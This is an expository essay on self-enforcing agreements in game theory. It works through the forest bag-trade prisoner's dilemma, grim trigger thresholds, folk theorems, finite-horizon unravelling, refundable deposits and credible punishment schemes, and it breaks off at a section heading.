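# Self-enforcing cooperation: repeated games, credible punishment and institutions, with human and non-human players

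## The cooperation problem and what makes an agreement self-enforcing

An agreement is self-enforcing when each party does best by keeping it, given that the others keep it and respond to breaches, so it doesn't need a court, a police force or a stronger neighbour to enforce it. Economists and political scientists use the idea to study cartels, treaties, long-distance trade and the sharing of fisheries and pastures, where an outside judge is often missing or too costly to use. Their main tool is the theory of repeated games. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and in a repeated game the same people face the same choice again and again. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) gave the basic test, which is that a party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected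 present value of continuing.

### A trade in which taking pays

Hofstadter (1983) gives a simple case in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Two people each want something the other has, and they must trade in secret. Each agrees to leave a bag at one spot in a forest and to pick up the other's bag at another. Either can leave an empty bag, and they will never meet or deal with each other again.

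A trader cooperates by leaving a full bag and defects by leaving an empty one. The table shows each trader's payoff, a number for how much they value the result, with the row trader's payoff first.

| | Other leaves a full bag | Other leaves an empty bag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Full bag** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Empty bag** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is what a trader gets by defecting on a cooperator (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the sucker's payoff for leaving a full bag and collecting an empty one (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Most writers also require R to exceed the average of T and S, which is 2.5 here, so that two traders cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other. Hofstadter's own numbers for the forest trade were 4, 2, 0 and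 −1. Adding 1 to each gives the table above without changing the game, because only the differences between payoffs matter.

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story about the prisoners.

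If the other trader leaves a full bag, leaving an empty one earns 5 and leaving a full one earns 3. If the other trader leaves an empty bag, leaving an empty one earns 1 and leaving a full one earns 0. Defecting, which here means leaving an empty bag, is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it earns more whatever the other trader does. Both traders defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by leaving full bags.

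Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In most games, equilibrium strategies are not dominant. In Avner Greif's *A Primer in Game Theory*, two drivers approach each other and each picks a side of the road. Neither side is dominant, since each driver wants to match the other, and the game has two obvious equilibria, with both drivers on the left or both on the right. In the forest trade, a player does best by defecting whatever the other does, so there is no need to guess the other's choice. This makes mutual defection hard to avoid by talking, because a promise to leave a full bag changes none of the four payoffs.

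Cooperation can also fail without secrecy or simultaneous moves. Greif's primer describes a trade in which one side goes first. The first mover gets 0.5 by staying out, 1 if the partner honours the deal and 0 if the partner cheats. The partner gets 1 by honouring the deal and 2 by cheating. The first mover can see that the partner would cheat, so no trade takes place. Greif thinks exchange is normally sequential like this, because some time nearly always passes between giving and receiving.

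### Repetition and the weight of the future

Now suppose the two traders want a regular supply and agree to exchange bags once a month for as long as both are around. The single exchange becomes the stage game, the interaction that the players repeat. A strategy is now a plan for what to do after every possible history of exchanges, rather than a single choice of "full" or "empty", so a trader can make next month's bag depend on what turned up this month.

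To compare such plans one has to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. The round after next gets weight δ², the one after that δ³, and so on. A steady 3 per month is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ).

(Call the sum V. From next month on the trader faces the same stream again, so V = 3 + δV, which gives the result.)

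δ can reflect either impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. A trader who cares equally about every month, but thinks the arrangement survives each month with probability 0.9, should weight next month's payoff by 0.9. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the mathematics is practically the same for both readings. The second is often easier to picture, since the expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), which is two when δ is 0.5 and ten when δ is 0.9. When both apply, they multiply, so an impatience weight of 0.95 and a survival chance of 0.8 give a δ of 0.76.

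Hofstadter gives an example in which δ falls sharply. After years of honest trade, one trader learns in confidence that the other is ill and will probably die within a month or two. An egoist would be strongly tempted to leave an empty bag, because the other trader has little time left to retaliate.

### Grim trigger and its threshold

The simplest strategy that uses the threat of future losses to deter defection is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until anyone defects, then defects forever. Hofstadter calls it "Massive Retaliatory Strike". If both traders always follow it, each earns 3 every month, worth 3/(1−δ).

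Consider a trader who leaves an empty bag this month instead. The payoff now is 5. From next month the other trader defects for good, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, which pays 1 a month. That stream starts one month late, so it is worth δ + δ² + … = δ/(1−δ). Keeping the agreement is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so δ ≥ 1/2. In letters, the condition is

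δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

Checking a deviation in the first month is enough, because a trader who has cooperated so far faces the same comparison in every later month. When δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.67, so the agreement fails. When δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating 9, so the agreement holds.

The threat behind all this is to defect for ever, and each trader would want to carry it out when the time came, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who defects. (Many other threats fail this test, which game theorists call subgame perfection.)

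Greif's primer uses harsher payoffs for the same problem: T = 5, R = 1, P = −8 and S = −15. Its formula for the cheat's payoff, 5 − 8/(1−δ), starts the punishment in the same round as the offence, which would make cheating unprofitable even for someone with no concern for the future. If the punishment starts a round later, the payoff is 5 − 8δ/(1−δ) and the threshold is 4/13, or about 0.31. This is well below one half because the players lose far more when cooperation ends.

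### Who makes the enforcer enforce?

Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile through the players' own future conduct. The older solution is an outside enforcer who changes the payoffs. If someone reliably finds every empty bag and fines its owner 3, the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the payoff from mutual defection falls from 1 to −2. Cooperation is then the dominant action, even between strangers who trade once. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) traces the economic model of contract to a legal and philosophical tradition in which market exchange would be impossible without a third party to punish stealing and reneging.

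An outside enforcer solves the traders' problem, but the analysis takes the enforcer's behaviour for granted. It does not explain why the enforcer looks for empty bags or why he would refuse a bribe from the trader who left one. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) raise the same objection to the prisoner's dilemma in *Laws and Authority*. The prisoners' payoffs are low when both confess because judges sentence them and jailers hold them, yet neither judges nor jailers appear in the matrix. A law does not alter what anyone is physically able to do, so it can change a person's payoff only by changing what other people do.

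In one example from Mailath and colleagues, merchants in Connecticut openly sold contraceptives for years while a statute forbade it, and no official intervened. In another, people in California kept applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory and that law had lapsed. Mailath and colleagues allow one exception, that passing a law may change people's payoffs directly by making them feel guilty about breaking it. They set it aside to see how far the argument goes without it. This leaves a gap, probably a large one in societies where most people think the law legitimate.

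Leonid Hurwicz took up the same difficulty in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He asked whether Juvenal's question leads to an infinite regress, with each level of guards needing another above it, and thought it need not. Three guards can stand in a circle, each watching the next. Voters can act as the top level of guardians, because they can throw out a supervisor who tolerates corruption and they gain by doing so. Hurwicz also believed that some people with power, whom he called intervenors, have standards that rule out corrupt behaviour.

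Hurwicz said the circle works only if watching makes people behave honestly, which is in doubt. In another of his cases, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. Mutual watching can sustain this bribery just as well as it can sustain honesty. The bribery ended when higher judicial officials, whose careers would benefit from a successful sting operation, had the members arrested.

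Hurwicz also denied that a Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing. Most game theorists say that it is, but the disagreement is mostly about which game to write down. An equilibrium among the legal moves may collapse once a player considers an illegal one, such as ambushing the other trader on the way to the forest. Hurwicz distinguished this legal game from the "true game", which includes every move the players could actually make. If an agreement is an equilibrium of the true game, no player can profit by breaking it alone, so no further guard is needed to make a breach unprofitable.

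This reasoning underlies the view of an institution as an equilibrium. An institution here means a system of rules, shared expectations and organisations that makes behaviour regular. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, contrast two schools. One follows the economic historian Douglass North in seeing institutions as the rules of the game, and treats enforcement as a separate matter that has a cost. The other, to which Greif and the political scientist Randall Calvert belong, includes the enforcers among the players and asks why each of them does what the rule requires. In Greif and Kingston's example, "everyone drives on the right" can last as a rule because each driver who expects others to follow it wants to follow it too. A law that sent women to the right and men to the left would not last, because drivers who expected others to follow it would not want to comply.

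On this view people respond to how they expect others to behave, including police and judges, and a written rule matters because everyone learns from it what to expect. Greif and Kingston regard the two schools as complements, and the older one does have more to offer on how new rules are chosen. The equilibrium view seems clearly better on enforcement, because the term "enforcement costs" names the problem without explaining why the enforcers act. The equilibrium view also helps to explain why wasteful institutions survive. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, Greif and Kingston argue that a reform might make everyone richer if the winners compensated the rulers who gave up power, but that nothing makes the winners pay once the rulers have given it up.

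Mailath and colleagues describe a "Game of Life" that contains every person and every possible act, but they concede that it is too complicated to analyse. Any usable model leaves some people out and takes their conduct as given, so an agreement can be called self-enforcing only relative to the players the model includes.

### What a designer can change

Someone who wants an agreement to last, and who cannot simply call on an honest enforcer, has four things to work with. A small extension of the grim trigger condition contains them all. Suppose a breach comes to light, to both traders at once, only with probability q, and that an undetected breach has no consequences. Then cooperation lasts if

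T − R ≤ q × (R − P) × δ/(1−δ).

The left side is the gain from cheating. The right side combines the chance of detection, the loss per round after detection, and the weight of the future. If every breach is detected (q = 1), this reduces to the earlier condition. The table changes one element at a time.

| Change to the forest trade | Lowest δ at which cooperation lasts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1/2 |
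| Gain from cheating falls (T = 4) | 1/3 |
| Only half of breaches come to light | 2/3 |
| Less to lose after detection (P = 2) | 2/3 |

The last row shows what happens when a trader caught cheating can easily find another partner. Hofstadter's traders each know of only one, so they have a lot to lose if the relationship ends, which helps to keep it going.

A designer can also sometimes raise δ, the weight on the next round, by making the rounds shorter. Two traders whose weight on next month is 0.4 can't sustain monthly exchange, because the threshold is one half. If they swap quarter-sized bags every week instead, all four payoffs shrink in proportion and the threshold stays the same, but the weight on the next round rises to about 0.8 (the fourth root of 0.4). The agreement then holds if the extra trips cost little.

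Scholars of international politics arrived at a similar list, since states have no government above them. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discusses ways to lengthen what political scientists call the shadow of the future, and stresses the ability to tell cooperation from defection. Axelrod and Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, from the same period, lists mutual interest, the shadow of the future and the number of players, and adds that decision makers often try to change the setting they act in. The number of players does not appear in a formula for two traders, but it matters in larger groups, partly because breaches become harder to trace and punish.

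None of these changes gets rid of mutual defection. At any δ below 1, a trader who expects an empty bag every month whatever happens loses 1 this month by leaving a full one and gains nothing later. "Always defect" is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game alongside grim trigger, and the folk theorems show that patient players can sustain many other outcomes. In Greif's *Endogenous Institutions and Game-theoretic Analysis*, the same holds for the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who did business through agents abroad. It would also have been an equilibrium for merchants to hire no agents and for agents to cheat if hired. A fine of 3 that was sure to be imposed for defecting would make cooperation the forest traders' only equilibrium. Repetition with δ above one half only makes cooperation possible, and whether two traders reach it depends on what each expects of the other.

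## Theory: what repetition makes possible

Two patient forest traders, Ada and Ben, could settle into many habits besides honest trade and permanent defection. They could take turns cheating each other, or Ada could cheat half the time while Ben tolerated it. The folk theorems describe how wide this range is. They got their name because game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. The theorems use average payoffs per round, calculated by multiplying the total discounted value of a stream of payoffs by 1−δ, so that a steady 3 a month averages 3.

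### The range of possible payoffs

A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing outcomes of the stage game. Suppose Ada and Ben watch the same coin toss every month. On heads both leave full bags, and on tails only Ben does. Ada then averages 4 and Ben 1.5, which is halfway between (3, 3) and (5, 0). Lotteries over the four outcomes can produce any pair in the four-sided region with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). Traders without a lottery can get close to any of these pairs by rotating among the outcomes.

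Some feasible pairs cannot last, because one trader would do better alone. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Ben's best response earns 5 if Ada leaves a full bag and 1 if she leaves an empty one, so his minmax payoff is 1, and so is hers. Ben can always secure 1 a month by leaving empty bags, so no equilibrium gives him less.

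Payoffs are individually rational when every player gets at least their minmax payoff. In the forest trade, this reduces the region to one with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓).

### The folk theorem and its proof

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) state the classical version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1.

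The proof is short because it only has to produce one set of strategies that works. Everyone follows the agreed path. If a single player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff for ever. (If several depart at once, everyone ignores it. This does no harm, since a Nash equilibrium only has to survive a change by one player.) Write v for a player's average payoff on the path and m for the minmax payoff. A breach brings a one-time gain of at most some fixed amount G, and from the next round on it costs v − m per round. The player therefore keeps to the path if

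G ≤ (v − m) × δ/(1−δ).

As δ approaches 1 the last factor grows without limit, so some δ is high enough however small v − m may be.

A player who breaches the forest trade gains at most 2. For honest trade v is 3, so the threshold for δ is the familiar one half. Under the coin toss Ben averages only 1.5, which raises the threshold to 0.8. An agreement that left him with 1.01 would need a δ of about 0.995.

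This proof doesn't show that the punishers would be willing to punish. The forest traders' threat is credible, but in other games punishing can hurt the punisher badly. Suppose two firms with no production costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. Either firm can hold the other's profit to 0 by making 12 units, which drives the price to zero, but then it earns nothing itself. Its rival has little reason to believe that it would do this forever.

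Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder punishment, in which players respond to any deviation by switching permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The threat is credible because each player's strategy in that equilibrium is a best reply to the others' strategies. Patient players can therefore sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the equilibrium does.

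Friedman's theorem covers fewer outcomes than the folk theorem. Suppose one of the two firms makes 6 units and the other 3. The price is 3 and they earn 18 and 9, as they would if the larger firm could commit to its output first. The folk theorem covers this outcome because both profits exceed the minmax payoff of 0, but Friedman's theorem does not, because the smaller firm earns less than the 16 it would get after a breakdown. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two theorems cover the same outcomes because the minmax payoff and the payoff from mutual defection are both 1. For games where the theorems differ, Fudenberg and Maskin constructed credible punishments that support most of the outcomes Friedman's theorem leaves out.

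### What the theorems leave open

These results prove that equilibria exist but give no reason to expect one rather than another. Equilibrium outcomes can be good, bad or lopsided. If Ada and Ben are patient enough, they can sustain payoffs of (3, 3), (4.3, 1.01) or (1.01, 4.3), so we can know that they have reached an equilibrium and still know almost nothing about how well either is doing.

Behaviour over any limited period is even less constrained than average payoffs. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, proved under mild conditions that sufficiently patient players could produce any finite sequence of actions in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In his example, both players defect in the first round. One player is then cheated in rounds two and five, the other in rounds three and four, and both cooperate from round six onwards. If either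 departs from this schedule, both defect permanently. With the forest payoffs, the schedule is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least one half, which is also the condition for honest trade from the start.

Finding the strategies can also be hard. According to *The myth of the Folk Theorem*, computing an equilibrium of a repeated game is in general no easier than computing one for a game played once, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

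The theorems also concern players whose δ is close to 1, and at a lower δ the range of sustainable outcomes shrinks in ways that are not obvious. When δ is 0.3, honest trade fails, but Ada and Ben could agree to take turns cheating, with Ada leaving the only full bag in odd months and Ben in even ones. A trader gives up only 1 by leaving a full bag for a partner who cheats, compared with 2 for a partner who is honest. Taking turns works when δ is at least 0.25, although it yields less than honest trade. Below about 0.23, only permanent mutual defection can be sustained, because a trader who leaves a full bag always gives up at least 1 now, and even the best possible future, 4⅓ a month instead of 1, is discounted too heavily to make up for it.

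Rasmusen argues that a theory that permits almost every outcome predicts very little. In his view, some models are empty because no observation could count against them. An economist who explains a price war or a truce as an equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game still has to explain why the firms would be in that equilibrium rather than another. His criticism seems right about predicting outcomes. The theory is more useful for working out which features of a situation make cooperation possible, where it does rule some possibilities out.

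Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a game in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets x and the cooperator gets −3. The game repeats forever, but the discount factor falls over time towards one half. If x is 5, no equilibrium contains any cooperation, even when the players start out extremely patient. If x is 4 and the discount factor falls slowly enough, the players can sustain every feasible and individually rational payoff.

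The grim trigger condition explains the difference. When δ is close to one half, the future loss from a breach is about 2. If x is 5, cheating gains 3, so cooperation is bound to fail late in the game, and because players expect that failure, it fails earlier too. If x is 4, cheating gains only 2, and the loss is always slightly larger than that because δ never quite falls to one half. Benoît and Krishna conclude that an infinite horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for a wide range of equilibria. They treat any repeated game as a finite run of rounds followed by an "end-game", and prove a folk theorem for every case in which the end-game contains a large enough threat.

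### A known last round

Now suppose Ada and Ben know that their twelfth exchange will be the last. In month 12 neither can gain anything later by cooperating, so both leave empty bags whatever has happened before. In month 11 they know that nothing they do will change month 12, so both leave empty bags again. The same reasoning applies to month 10 and so on back to month 1. This argument, called backward induction, gives the same result for 12 rounds or 12,000. Rasmusen shows that the result holds even without the stricter requirement of subgame perfection, since no Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has any cooperation along its path.

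Knowing which round is the last harms cooperation more than the shortness of the relationship does. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly eight rounds with one that might end after any round and lasts eight on average. After seven rounds, the fixed game has one round left, while the other, if it is still going, will last eight more on average.

*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the players do have common knowledge of the number of rounds, they need some other threat that still works near the end.

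In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved that under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible and individually rational payoffs. The main condition is that every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the forest trade needs an extra option to meet this condition.

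Suppose each trader can also call the forest warden, who confiscates both bags and fines anyone who did not call him. A trader who calls gets 0, and one who does not call when the other does gets −1. "Both call" is now an equilibrium worth 0 each, alongside "both leave empty bags", worth 1 each. Ada and Ben can agree to exchange full bags until the last three months and empty ones after that, and to call the warden in every remaining month if either cheats early. If they do not discount future payoffs, a trader who cheats in the last full-bag month gains 2 that month and loses 3 over the three that remain. Those three months need no further threat, because leaving empty bags and calling the warden are both equilibria of the single exchange. Over 100 months, the traders average 2.94 each a month.

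*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) later gave the exact condition, which is weaker. It is enough for one player to have two different equilibrium payoffs at the outset, if the threat against that player can help create a threat against a second, and so on until every player can be threatened.

### A small chance of an unusual opponent

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found the unravelling result disturbing, because people in experiments often cooperate for much of a finite game. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* keeps the game unchanged but adds a small doubt about one player. Ada is an ordinary egoist, but Ben thinks there is some probability q that she can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move.

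If Ada leaves an empty bag after Ben has left a full one, she gives herself away. It becomes common knowledge that she is an egoist, backward induction takes over and both defect until the end. She can avoid this by imitating tit for tat. In units where mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation 1, let cheating pay a and being cheated pay b. With n rounds left, giving herself away earns Ada at most a in total. Imitation earns her at least q(n−2) + 4b − a, which grows with n, so imitation is strictly better if

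n > (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

Subtracting 1 from the forest payoffs and halving the result puts them into these units, which gives a = 2 and b = −0.5. If q is 10%, the bound is 62 rounds, so Ada acts exactly like tit for tat for at least the first 38 rounds of a 100-round game and at least the first 938 of a 1,000-round game. If q is 1%, the bound rises to 602. Ben also has good reason to cooperate for most of the game. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length. Their bounds are loose. In one case, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, but Kreps and colleagues expect it only in the last round.

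Cooperation survives even if Ben knows that Ada is an egoist, as long as she is not sure that he knows. She then acts like a tit-for-tat player in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he also gains from the cooperation.

The kind of doubt matters more than the amount. If each player only suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperation until near the end is an equilibrium, but so is defection throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin generalised this by letting each player be "crazy" with a small probability and choosing what the crazy type does. One type follows a given path for as long as everyone else does, then switches to a one-shot equilibrium. By varying the type, they could bring a long two-player game close to any individually rational outcome. A small doubt therefore brings back the whole range of equilibria of the infinite game. It explains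 cooperation in particular only if people have reason to suspect each other of playing tit for tat rather than some other strategy. That is plausible because tit for tat is so simple, but it is an assumption about people and does not follow from the theorem.

### Refundable deposits

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) uses money to create the missing threat. After each exchange, once both traders have seen what was in the bags, each may pay a fixed deposit to a neutral intermediary. The intermediary returns the deposits when the game ends, except to the trader who first broke the agreement by cheating or failing to pay a deposit. After a breach, the traders stop paying deposits and leave empty bags.

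For example, in a three-month relationship with a δ of 0.9, each trader might deposit 1 after the first exchange and 1 after the second. For each month, the table shows the value to a trader, from that month onwards, of keeping the agreement and of cheating immediately.

| Month | Keep, without deposits | Keep, with deposits | Cheat now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.13 | 7.85 | 6.71 |
| 2 | 5.70 | 6.50 | 5.90 |
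| 3 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Without deposits, a trader would cheat in month 3, and the agreement would unravel from there. With deposits, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating in every month, and a slightly larger deposit would make it strictly better at the end, where the two are tied. The deposits are voluntary, and each trader prefers to pay them. The arrangement costs each trader 0.28 because the money comes back later than it went in. This particular scheme works for any δ of at least three quarters.

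The total stake must be at least T − R, which is 2 here, because in the last month only the stake offsets the temptation to cheat. Salizzoni and colleagues show that this minimum depends on neither δ nor the number of rounds. In a long game the players can build it up from very small deposits, at a cost that shrinks towards zero. Their main theorem extends the scheme to any stage game. If Friedman's punishment would deter patient players from leaving a path of play in the infinite game, by at least a small margin, deposits can sustain the same path in a long enough finite game. But deposits do not make up for impatience, and in the forest trade they fail at any δ below one half, however long the game.

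The scheme also needs an intermediary who sees every action correctly, applies the refund rule and stays solvent. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that it "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". By the third month of the example, the intermediary is holding 4 units of other people's money. In the model, he has no interests of his own, so nothing in it explains why he gives the money back. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest that a smart contract, a program that releases funds automatically when set conditions hold, could replace him, including in dealings between artificial agents. That would remove the risk that he steals the money, but someone would still have to report truthfully to the program whether the bags were full.

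## Theory: which punishments are credible

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out, such as one firm's threat in the last section to flood the market forever. If its rival breached their agreement and then shut down, the firm would earn 0 by making 12 units but 36 by making 6, so it would have no reason to keep flooding the market. The Nash condition doesn't rule out such threats because it only requires that no player would gain by changing strategy at the outset, when everyone expects the agreement to hold.

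### Subgame perfection and the one-shot test

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Grim trigger is one example. Every threat in such an equilibrium is credible, meaning that the players who must carry out a punishment prefer to do so when the time comes.

Tit for tat is not a credible punishment, at least with the forest payoffs. Suppose δ is 0.8 and Ada cheated last month while Ben left a full bag. If each now copies the other's last move, Ben leaves an empty bag this month, Ada leaves one next month, and they keep alternating. Ben's payoffs are then 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, with a discounted value of about 13.9. If he instead ignores the offence and leaves a full bag, they return to honest trade, which is worth 15 to him. Ben therefore does better by forgiving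 Ada than by punishing her.

Two tit-for-tat players are never in a subgame perfect equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If δ is above 2/3, the victim prefers to forgive, and if it is below 2/3, a trader gains by cheating in the first place. At exactly 2/3, either trader would gain by leaving a full bag after a month of mutual defection. The two players are still in a Nash equilibrium, though, whenever δ is at least 2/3.

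Strategies in a discounted repeated game are subgame perfect if and only if no player, after any history, gains by departing from their strategy once and then returning to it. We therefore only need to check single departures, which avoids the endless task of checking every alternative strategy after every history.

*Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, gives the proof. Suppose Ada has a profitable plan that departs from her strategy several times. If undoing the last departure removes the gain, that departure was profitable by itself. If the gain remains, we undo the next-to-last one, and continue until a single profitable departure is left. If her plan contains infinitely many departures, discounting makes everything after some distant date worth less than half her gain, so she can drop the departures after that date and still come out ahead.

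The result requires discounting. In the notes' counterexample, one person chooses between a and b in every period, forever, and gets 1 if she chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b is a mistake, but switching to a in any single period doesn't raise her payoff.

### A short, harsh punishment

Players need a reason to punish, and the obvious one is that they will be punished if they don't. Fudenberg and Maskin describe how earlier theorists used this idea in a proof for players who do not discount the future. The other players hold a cheat to the minmax payoff just long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating. They do the same to anyone who refuses to take part, for long enough to make refusing unprofitable, then to anyone who refuses to punish the refuser, and so on.

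The ladder of punishments can fail when players discount future payoffs. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, a player who holds the other to 0 gets −2. If the agreement is worth 0.5 a round to each player, a round of punishment lowers the offender's payoff by 0.5 and the punisher's by 2.5. Each punishment on the ladder must therefore last about five times as long as the one below it. But with discounting, even an endless punishment causes only a finite loss in present value, so at any δ below 1, eventually no punishment on the ladder is long enough.

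For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replaced the ladder with a single punishment that can restart. After any breach, each player minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to the agreed path. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again. It must be long enough to make cheating unprofitable, but short enough that the players would rather complete it than refuse for ever. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that such a length always exists if the players are patient enough, so credible punishment can sustain every feasible outcome that gives both more than their minmax payoffs.

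Suppose Ada and Ben have a third option besides leaving a full bag (C) or an empty one (D). A trader who chooses harm (H) leaves an empty bag and also wrecks part of the other's store. Compared with D, H lowers the victim's payoff by 1 and the wrecker's by at least 2. The table gives the row trader's payoffs.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **C** | 3 | 0 | −1 |
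| **D** | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **H** | 1 | −1 | −2 |

H earns less than D whatever the other trader does, so nobody would choose it in a single exchange. But it lowers the minmax payoff from 1 to 0, because a trader who faces H can get at most 0, by playing D.

Ada and Ben agree to play C every month. If either departs from this, both play H for one month and then return to C. If either refuses to play H, both must play it the month after, and so on until both have done it. Two one-shot checks are enough:

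- A trader who cheats gets 5 instead of 3 this month and −2 instead of 3 next month.
- A trader who refuses to play H gets 0 instead of −2 this month and −2 instead of 3 next month.

In both cases the trader gains 2 now and loses 5 a month later, so the agreement holds if 5δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4. Grim trigger requires δ ≥ 0.5, so at δ = 0.45 Ada and Ben can trade honestly only because they are able to hurt each other.

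No punishment can bring the threshold below 0.4. A player who cheats gets 5 now and can guarantee at least 0 in each later month, while steady cooperation is worth 3/(1−δ), which is less than 5 when δ is below 0.4. In the original game, without H, grim trigger already holds a cheater to the minmax payoff of 1, so by the same reasoning no punishment can bring the threshold there below one half.

### Three or more players

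Mutual minmaxing may be impossible in a larger group, because the actions that minmax Ada may not be the ones that minmax Ben. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the folk theorem can then fail. Their counterexample amounts to a game in which three players each choose heads or tails, and all get 1 if the three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. The folk theorem would therefore predict equilibria with average payoffs close to 0, but no equilibrium has an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

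To see why, note that under any plan for the three players, including plans that involve chance, at least two of them choose the same side with probability one half or more. The third can choose that side too and get a match with probability at least 1/4. So in every round some player can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/4. Let a be the average payoff in the worst equilibrium. A player who does this gets at least (1−δ)/4 + δa, because no equilibrium that follows can be worse than a. If a were below 1/4, this would be more than a, and the player would breach.

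All three players here have the same interests, so nobody can reward a punisher without rewarding the offender too. Fudenberg and Maskin rule this out with a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. This makes it possible to raise or lower one player's payoff without changing anyone else's.

Under that condition, their construction works in three stages. The players follow the agreed path until someone, say Ada, departs from it. The others then minmax her long enough to wipe out her gain. After that, everyone moves permanently to an outcome slightly worse for Ada than the original agreement, with a small bonus for each of the others. If Ben refuses to help punish Ada, the players start again with Ben as the offender, and he loses his bonus. Punishers lose a limited amount and receive the bonus forever,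 so patient players are willing to punish. A bonus of 0.1 a month makes up for a total loss of 10 once δ is about 0.99.

That figure shows how patient players may have to be for the theorem to apply. The proof shows only that some δ below 1 is high enough, so the theorem may not cover a group whose members put a weight of 0.9 on the next month.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found that full dimensionality asks for more than the argument needs. It lets the group adjust everybody's payoffs independently and at the same time, but an equilibrium only has to deter one person at a time. For that it is enough to have one outcome per player which that player likes less than the outcomes reserved for the others. Such outcomes exist as long as no two players have equivalent preferences, meaning that they rank all outcomes, and all lotteries over outcomes,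 in the same way. (The one extra requirement is that nobody is indifferent to everything.)

Suppose three traders divide a fixed total every month. Any two of their payoffs determine the third, so full dimensionality fails. But each trader wants a larger share for themselves, so the weaker condition holds and the folk theorem still applies.

Abreu and colleagues also show that their condition is close to the weakest possible, since it is necessary in any game where no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time. If all players can be held to those payoffs at once, even identical preferences do not make punishment less credible, because mutual minmaxing works again. For players who share preferences, Abreu and colleagues report a result by Quan Wen that replaces the minmax payoff with a higher floor that accounts for a response by any player with the same preferences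 as the target. In the matching game, that floor is the 1/4 found above.

Punishers must sometimes act at random to keep a player's payoff low, as a goalkeeper must when facing a penalty taker. This creates a further difficulty, because the other players see what a punisher did but not whether he chose it at random, and he may privately prefer one action. The solution in both papers is to make his later payoff depend slightly on what he did, which cancels any advantage of his preferred action and makes him willing to randomise.

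### One punishment per player

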